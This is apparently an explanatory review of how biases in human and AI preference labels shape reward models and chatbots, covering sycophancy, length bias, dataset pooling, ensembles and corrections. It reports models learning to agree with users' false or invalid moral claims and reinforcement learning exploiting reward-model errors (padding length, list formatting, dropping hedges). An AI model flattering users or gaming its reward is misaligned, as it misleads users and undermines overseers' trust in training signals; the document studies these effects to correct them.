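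The large Qwen model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave way 35% of the time, and one trained with the labels reversed did so 0.6% of the time. Yet only 11 examples in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the chatbot wrongly giving in. Blank and colleagues conclude that many examples each carried a little of the signal. Human raters might unintentionally cause the same transfer by choosing a stronger model's answers for their quality, which would also pass on its other habits.

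AI judges may also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model using an AI judge that applied these rubrics.

After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the rubric emphasised the value and 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. Training enlarged this gap, which was only 0.3 points after 10 steps. But the final gap of 2.95 points is modest, particularly since the researchers had picked values likely to produce an effect. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

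Information about the user had a larger effect, without any further training. In the same study, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. It rose in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect. The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so these figures don't estimate how often inappropriate agreement happens in real use. They show that two copies of the same model can differ in sycophancy because their prompts contain different information about the user.

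A biased model is therefore weak evidence that its raters were biased. A chatbot may flatter users because its raters rewarded flattery, but it could also have learned to do so from example answers, another model's outputs or an AI judge, or it may be responding to a user profile. Rater bias also doesn't reliably predict model bias. In the worked example, the raters were biased toward agreement, but the chatbot agreed only 5% of the time because the raters cared more about accuracy and could recognise it.

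## What adding vendors or datasets can average out

Training can enlarge a small bias in the labels, so a developer might try to remove the bias beforehand by hiring a different vendor or combining labels from several datasets. How well this works depends on how much of the bias the datasets share.

### Shared bias, dataset-specific bias and sampling noise

Let $b_k$ be the bias measured in dataset $k$, such as how much more often raters choose the longer answer than its quality warrants. It has three parts:

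$$b_k = m + d_k + e_k$$

The shared part $m$ is the same in every dataset. The dataset-specific part $d_k$ comes from that dataset's raters, instructions, prompts and answers, and averages zero over all the datasets that people might collect. The sampling noise $e_k$ arises because each dataset has a limited number of labels. Averaging $K$ datasets with equal weight gives

$$\bar b = m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(d_k+e_k), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar b)=\frac{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2}{K}$$

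where $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the dataset-specific part and the noise. If the datasets are independent, the variances in the sum add up to $K(\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2)$, and dividing the sum by $K$ divides its variance by $K^2$. Adding datasets therefore shrinks the dataset-specific part and the noise toward zero but leaves $m$ unchanged. Collecting more labels for one dataset shrinks only the noise.

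Switching vendors instead replaces one dataset-specific part with another. The new part could be larger or smaller, so switching without measuring the bias doesn't reduce it on average. A switch also changes only some of $d_k$. If the developer keeps the same instructions, prompts and answers, their effects carry over to the new vendor's labels.

Combining labels from ten vendors averages out differences between the vendors, but not the effect of instructions that all ten received. The shared bias that remains in the combined labels includes that effect, even if it has nothing to do with human nature.

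### What three agreement gaps can establish

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreeability gaps of 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gaps have a mean of 6.9 and a standard deviation of 4.8. Sampling noise accounts for little of that spread, since each gap has a standard error of about 0.6 points or less.

If the three datasets are a random sample of the datasets that people might collect, a 95% interval for the shared part is

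$$6.9 \pm 4.30\times\frac{4.8}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 6.9 \pm 11.9$$

or roughly −5 to 19 points. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three values give a poor estimate of the spread. The interval includes zero, and it also includes values well above the largest gap observed. Excluding ties doesn't help much, as the corresponding interval for how often the more agreeable answer wins is 48% to 66%. Three datasets therefore cannot settle how large the shared part is.

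Adding datasets would narrow the interval, but adding labels from the same three sources would barely change it. With five datasets with the same mean and spread, the interval would run from about 1 to 13 points, and with ten, from about 3 to 10. These calculations assume that the datasets are independent and that variation between them is roughly normal, and three values are too few to check either assumption. The shared part would also include warranted agreement, so even a precise estimate would not measure bias alone.

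On the same numbers, pooling might achieve little. Suppose the true shared part is 6.9 points and the standard deviation between datasets is 4.8. The typical (root-mean-square) gap in a single dataset is then 8.4 points. Pooling three datasets reduces it to 7.4, and pooling more cannot bring it below 6.9. Switching to another dataset at random leaves it at 8.4. A developer who measured the gaps first could do better by choosing Community Alignment, although its small gap may partly reflect how similar its answers were.

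### Other reasons for datasets to share a bias

Human nature is only one possible source of a shared bias. The table lists four others and what would happen to each if a developer changed only the vendor.

| Possible cause | Effect of changing only the vendor |
|---|---|
| Similar instructions, such as to prefer the more "helpful" answer | Little, if the developer supplies the instructions |
| The same or similar models writing the answers | None |
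| The same people working through several platforms | Some, depending on how many work for both vendors |
| Raters who consult chatbots | Possibly large, since platforms differ widely |

The instructions for HH-RLHF asked raters to choose the more helpful reply, and those for the HelpSteer datasets asked for a helpfulness score. Raters who take "helpful" to mean thorough and supportive would favour long, agreeable answers in both. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects and separate project documents for Meta and xAI, which suggests that instructions depend more on the client than on the vendor. But Chatbot Arena gave its voters no rubric, and they favoured agreement about as strongly as HH-RLHF's raters did, so similar instructions can't explain that match.

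Models from different developers may write similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests both within and across model families. If these models usually put more useful material in their longer answers, raters everywhere will favour longer answers without being biased. This cannot fully explain the preference for longer answers, because they also won more often on Stack Exchange, where people wrote the answers.

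Smith (2025) reports in Fortune that Meta hired contract workers through two platforms, Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier. The contractors could compare Meta's projects with similar ones for other clients, so at least some had probably worked for several companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that Scale AI's customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It also describes a black market in worker accounts, so a vendor may not know who is doing the rating.

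The overlap in workers is far from complete, though. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats earlier figures in which half of OpenAI's crowdworkers were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, while Anthropic's were mostly white. Shared workers also probably don't explain why paid raters and Chatbot Arena's unpaid visitors have similar preferences.

Raters who ask a chatbot which answer is better would bring its preferences into the labels, whichever company hired them. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors had lost their jobs for this kind of shortcut. Some projects may permit it. The guidelines for the people who labelled data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series of reward models, mentioned using language models.

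The best estimate of how often participants in online studies use AI to complete them comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with records of 712,930 submissions to Prolific studies. Although 68% of them had used ChatGPT on at least one study, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's optional detector doesn't screen. The study couldn't detect the use of other chatbots, so the true rate could be higher.

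Chatbot use may be much more common on other platforms. In surveys of 250 people about drones and privacy, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They judged written answers by signs such as copying and pasting, so chatbot use could be less common for simple choices.

In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic version of an answer about half the time, while commercial chatbots chose it roughly 80% of the time. At those rates, if chatbots made 1% of the choices in a dataset, they would raise the sycophantic version's win rate by about 0.3 percentage points. The increase would be about 3 points if they made 10% of the choices and about 24 points if they made 80%.

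Chatbot use can't explain the biases in the early OpenAI and Anthropic datasets, because the companies collected that data before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. So each of the four causes fails to explain a bias in at least one dataset. Together, they could still be much of the reason the biases recur, if different causes acted in different datasets.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also average after training, by scoring each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble, and combining the scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles at Google on Reddit summaries, HH-RLHF conversations and news summaries. They trained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each version five times for every task,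 producing 25 reward models per task at each model size.

For a given task and size, the 25 models predicted held-out labels about equally well. But when two models from different starting versions chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. So some errors were specific to one model, and averaging could reduce them.

In Reddit summarization, summaries selected with a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time on average. Using an ensemble of five reward models built on the same T5 version raised this to 87.3%, and building the five on different versions raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same labels, which may have inflated all three figures. The ensembles also did better when judged by a separate language model that was not trained on those labels.

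Reinforcement learning then exploited errors that all the members shared. On the HH-RLHF task, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push answers so far from the labelled examples that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement is then easily mistaken for certainty.

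The list result also shows that ensemble members can share an error even when the labels show no visible bias, since raters had not favoured that format. Every member learned from the same labels for a given task, so averaging removed only the differences due to random seeds and left all of that dataset's bias, including the part specific to it. A direct test of pooling would train each member on labels from different raters.

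Fein and colleagues later lengthened correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to 480. The OpenAssistant reward model scored the longer versions higher, while several newer models scored them lower, sometimes below a wrong answer. All five models tested gave lower scores to hedged answers. Averaging scores across this more varied ensemble might therefore cancel some of the length bias but would keep the penalty for hedging. Three of the five models came from the same Skywork project, so even this ensemble was less varied than five unrelated models would be.

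### Panels of AI judges and human crowds

Researchers have measured shared errors more precisely in language models that judge answers. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$, so adding similar judges soon brings almost no benefit. A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives the corresponding limit on accuracy. For example, if each member is right 84% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, no number of them can exceed about 94%.

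*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges built from five open models. Their correlation of 0.21 made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Stronger models shared more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each more than 90% accurate, but their correlation of 0.56 made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

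Changing the provider made little difference to how correlated the judges were. On the same answer pairs, leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's own models. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate by themselves, at 93.3%, so a panel with more independent judges is not always more accurate.

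Kohli found a similar pattern with nine judges from seven model families, which were worth about 2.2 independent votes on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. By the same measure, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three such tests. That comparison probably makes the human labels look more independent than they are, because the majority of 100 human raters defined the correct answer, so any mistake most of them shared would have counted as correct.

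A study of sports betting avoids this problem, since football scores don't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011), fans bet more than $20,000 over a season of American football on whether each favourite would win by more than a set margin, called the point spread. The researchers used spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage, but the crowd still chose favourites more often than underdogs, even when the bettors knew this.

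The bias grew during the season, which Simmons and colleagues attribute to how people explained their successes and failures. So feedback about the truth doesn't always correct a common intuition, although it did for some of the advisers in the psychology experiments. But when the crowd estimated the difference in points instead of betting against the spread, its predictions were unbiased. Changing the question removed a bias that averaging over more bettors could not, so a bias that everyone in a crowd shares can depend on how they are asked for their judgment.

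### Mixing datasets with opposed preferences

Pooling two datasets looks most useful when they have opposite biases. Movva and colleagues found that preferences on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. They warn that conflicting preferences in a mixture "may wash out" or affect a chatbot in unexpected ways, because standard RLHF doesn't model disagreement.

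Suppose raters choose the answer with a joke 60% of the time in one dataset and 40% of the time in another of equal size. In the combined data the joke wins half the time, so a Bradley-Terry reward model that treats all prompts alike learns to score answers the same with or without a joke. That is correct if both preferences were biases. But if jokes suited only the first dataset's questions, both groups of raters may have been right. The combined model would then predict these choices no better than chance, while a separate model for each dataset could predict 60% of them.

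A flexible reward model can avoid this loss by using the prompt to learn when jokes are welcome, but it can preserve biases in the same way. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured it. A model trained on both could learn to reward such agreement only for prompts like Chatbot Arena's. The average bias would look modest, but people who write like Chatbot Arena's visitors would still get responses that agree with their invalid moral claims.

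The size of each dataset also matters, because developers usually combine individual pairs rather than dataset averages. Combining all the pairs behind the three agreement gaps gives an overall gap of 5.5 points instead of 6.9, because Community Alignment supplies just over half of the pairs. If one dataset supplied nearly all the pairs, adding the others would average out very little.

An average can also hide opposite patterns within the datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared low-stakes claims with high-stakes claims, where more could depend on the answer.

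| Agreeability gap, in points | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 12.5 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 7.8 | 16.3 |
| Community Alignment | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Mean of the three | 7.1 | 7.0 |

When the stakes were high, the preference for agreement more than doubled in Chatbot Arena and fell by about three-quarters in HH-RLHF. These changes offset each other in the means, which show no effect of stakes.

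## What changes when the task or the correction changes

Combining datasets does not remove a bias they share, so a developer who wants to remove it has to change the rating task, the labels or the score. Changing the task also helps show where a bias comes from. If raters stop favouring long answers when they get different instructions, the size of that preference depends on the instructions and is not set by human nature, even if the preference appears in every vendor's data.

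### Changing the rating task

The cleanest test would have the same raters judge the same chatbot answers under two protocols, but nobody seems to have published one for length, agreement or confidence. The nearest evidence comes from psychology. Sah and colleagues found that free feedback removed most of a confident adviser's persuasive advantage. Simmons and colleagues found in a football study that asking for an estimate instead of a bet removed the bias toward favourites. So changing the protocol can reduce or remove a bias, at least in tasks with a known right answer.

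Rating forms can ask about correctness separately from overall quality. Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters check for errors and another score overall quality, and found that the overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors and to answers that misreported the prompt. A separate question about correctness can therefore recover information that a single label loses. But the raters checking for errors still missed most of them, especially in assertive answers.

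*Style Over Substance* collected separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language, so the experts' preference for longer answers did not hide the factual errors they caught. Separate ratings help only if raters can judge each quality. The accuracy rating helped little with crowdworkers, who barely distinguished correct answers from badly wrong ones, and neither group was good at noticing spelling and grammar mistakes.

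More time and better tools might help, but the evidence is limited. Being allowed to search the web was not enough to remove bias among Hosking and colleagues' raters. WebGPT's raters had cited sources and spent much longer on each comparison, but they still chose the longer answer about as often as raters in other projects, who judged different answers.

Matching answers on length is difficult because a word limit narrows the gap but still leaves one answer longer than the other. PRISM limited every reply to about 50 words, yet its raters chose the "overly lengthy" reply about as often as Chatbot Arena's voters did. An exact match would keep length out of the labels, but then the labels couldn't teach a reward model how long an answer should be, and the model might acquire a preference for length from another source.

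The answers shown to raters also affect what a reward model learns about relevance. Community Alignment's raters disliked advice about sustainability, apparently because it didn't fit their questions. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalize such advice even on questions where the environment matters. They suggest sampling answers to guard against such associations, which developers can do before paying for any labels.

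The preference for formatting seems to vary a good deal with the task. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with and without headings, bullets and bold text, and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the majority of three raters chose the more structured answer about 90% of the time, which corresponds to roughly 80% for single votes. The 57% figure is based on only 60 verdicts and could be off by 12 points or more, but that isn't enough to explain the difference. The raters and answers also differed between the two studies, so the task is only one possible reason.

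For agreement, the most obvious change is to have one person write the prompt and another judge the replies. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement with a false belief because they share it, or because they find the agreeing reply kinder and more supportive even though they don't share the belief. Separating the roles should weaken the first tendency but may do little about the second.

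### Changing the labels

A developer who can't rerun the rating task can edit the labels it produced. Chatbot Arena's voters often preferred a harmful answer to a correct refusal. Movva and colleagues scored each pair of answers by how strongly it showed this contrast, reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the highest-scoring pairs, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the original labels had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other parts, including mathematics and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

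The same edit raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leaderboard score by 112 points, putting it ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points. On the Elo scale used in chess, a gain of 112 points raises a chatbot's chance of beating an opponent it had been tied with from 50% to about 66%.

Relabelling worked well here because the researchers could say which answer should have won. Length alone doesn't show which answer should have won, since the longer one is often better. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from WebGPT until length no longer predicted the label, and a reward model trained on the remaining pairs was barely better than chance. Agreement is an intermediate case, because a developer could reverse labels that reward agreement with a plainly false claim but would first need a reliable way to find them.

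Counterfactual augmentation adds new examples without changing the old labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork collection where neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, and the researchers labelled the original chosen answer as better than the rewrite. They then trained the reward model further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

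On average, the share of test pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The change in disagreement varied widely between features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure, such as lists | +4.7 |

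Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

The design of the new pairs makes overcorrection likely. The feature always appears only in the losing answer, so a reward model can fit the pairs by learning to penalize the feature. Training it to ignore the feature would also require pairs in which the winning answer has the feature. The method therefore suits jargon and vagueness, which people disliked in these tests, but is poorly suited to lists, which they liked.

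### Correcting a score for length

A third option is to leave the data unchanged and adjust the score. Style control does this for leaderboards based on human votes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does it for an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The test's designers had left length uncorrected because people showed a similar bias, but it turned out that developers could raise their scores substantially by making answers longer.

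The correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{L_m-L_b}{\mathrm{SD}} + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the general strengths of the chatbot and the baseline, and $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of their answers. SD is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of three counts as almost 1. Setting the two lengths equal removes the middle term, and the average of what remains is the length-controlled win rate.

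Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking chatbots to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Win rate against the baseline | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original score | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, original score | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
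| Claude 2.1, original score | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction removed nearly all the effect for Mixtral but little of it for Claude 2.1, whose detailed answers still scored 12 points higher than its concise ones, compared with 15 before the correction. Perhaps Claude's detailed answers really were better.

Removing the AI judge's preference for length raised the judge's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 chatbots the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking did not yet adjust for length, so it still reflected the voters' own preference for longer answers. The closer match therefore suggests that the judge's preference for length was stronger than the voters'.

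A correction can also inflate a score. If a developer cuts every answer to a few characters except the ones that do well, the regression attributes the losses to shortness and adjusts the score upward. When Dubois and colleagues cut a GPT-4 model's answers in this way, they scored 3.7% on the original test but 25.9% on a length-controlled version that put no limit on the length term. With the limit the researchers adopted, the same answers still scored 12.2%. Cutting the answers would not have helped a developer in this case, because GPT-4 models' complete answers normally scored at least 30% on the length-controlled test.

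### A minimal penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues derived a correction for agreement from their theorem on how training amplifies it. They look for the trained model closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, on condition that it agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. The solution is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

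$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $k$ is the optimisation strength, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{ks}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.20 more than every correction. The penalty is then exactly 0.20 at any strength, and a model that agreed 30% of the time before training still does so afterwards. If instead one correction in 20 has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the penalty is about 0.12 at strength 1 and zero at strength 5, because at that strength training already favours the corrections.

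The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so it leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place. It also requires a way to detect agreement during training and to know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues point out that users often imply their views rather than state them, that neutrality is hard to tell from mild endorsement, and that training would exploit any consistent mistake in the detector. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so they also propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs.

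They describe their correction as theoretical and did not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman had already shown that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward makes the selected answers less sycophantic. Nobody has yet measured whether the minimal correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty.

### When one bias replaces another

All these corrections target one feature at a time. Lamparth and colleagues argue that training may then exploit another feature instead, which they call reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a Skywork reward model and this corrected reward:

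$$\tilde{R} = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ is now the price of 100 tokens. They ran the training four times at each of three prices.

| Result after training | No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | Largest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
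| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which means the penalty caused the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that hedges take up space and reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty further encourages dropping them. This fits the rise in confidence but explains less of the 15-point fall in accuracy, which may also have come from leaving out useful reasoning. The penalty was also harsh. In a separate benchmark, the same reward model scored better answers about 9 points above worse ones on average, so at the highest penalty, cutting 100 tokens improved the score by nearly as much as replacing a bad answer with a good one.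 A gentler penalty on a larger model might do less harm.

Penalising length might also favour replies that side with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

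### Why ordinary tests miss the substitution

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by how it affects the true quality of the trained model's answers and whether it changes any other unwanted feature.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
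| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish success, with or without a side effect, from overcorrection or harmful substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The reason is that the outcome also depends on the model that the reward will train. In the simplified case used for the proof, where features are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, removing a length term with weight 1 changes the average of any other feature $j$ by

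$$-k\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(\text{length},\, j)$$

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. Suppose one model's long answers are usually its careful ones. Discouraging length then makes that model less accurate. If another model's long answers are mostly padded and wrong, the same correction makes it more accurate. The reward model gets identical results on the fixed collection in both cases.

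A re-test of Huang and colleagues' 2025 calibration method showed a similar problem. The method reduced the average correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval's instructions from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools answers to different instructions, but training and selection compare answers to the same instruction. Among answers to the same instruction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter ones after calibration, and three of these had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics problems, using one of the corrected reward models to select the best of several answers lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

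Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, sometimes only in the reviewers' own re-test. Twelve others reported better answers after training or selection but did not track enough other features, and the remaining 13 did not measure whether answers improved. None measured how confident the resulting model's answers sounded. None of the 30 reported enough to rule out a substitution, though this doesn't mean that the methods failed.

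The remedy is to use the corrected reward on at least two starting models, either in a short training run or to select among sampled answers, and then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such measurements can distinguish the outcomes. However, a bias could still move to a feature that wasn't measured.

### Whether AI judges escape the biases

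Developers could also replace human raters with language models. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such judges, including seven reward models, for 12 biases. They built their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, from answer pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. For features such as length and flattery, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and weakening it in the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed pairs if it judged that the rewrite had changed which answer was better. The table shows how often a judge that had chosen correctly switched to the worse answer after the rewrite.

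| Judge | Length | Assertive tone | Sycophancy | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 35.3% | 39.7% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 12.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 15.5% | 6.3% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 20.7% | 19.8% | 23.3% |

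AI judges clearly have these biases, though the better ones have them much less. Length misled every judge in the table more than an assertive tone or sycophancy did. Accuracy on the original pairs predicted robustness poorly. The two reward models at the bottom of the table were both about 83% accurate, but one switched to the worse answer twice as often as the other.

The figures near 10% probably overstate the bias of the best judges, because many verdicts also changed in the other direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's net loss was over 21 points. But the filtering may have made the rewritten pairs easier, in which case the net losses understate the bias. The newest judges tested are from 2025, and current ones may do better.

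JudgeBiasBench treats the human label as correct, so it can't detect a bias that a judge shares with HelpSteer3's raters. People also didn't judge the rewritten pairs. When people and AI judges have seen the same answers, the AI judges have often been more biased. In *Judging the Judges*, four of the five AI judges, all except GPT-4o, chose the formatted version almost every time, while the two people chose it 57% of the time. Commercial chatbots also favoured sycophantic answers far more than people did in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

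Training can make AI judges more robust. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on data that included extra losing answers, which were flawed and had conspicuous biased features. The rate of switching to the worse answer fell from 31.2% to 9.3% with a training objective that compared the better answer with all the losing ones at once. But the new model was more accurate on the rewritten pairs (83.7%) than on the originals (77.2%), while a judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. Easier pairs could explain some of the difference, but the model may also have learned to penalize length or a confident tone.
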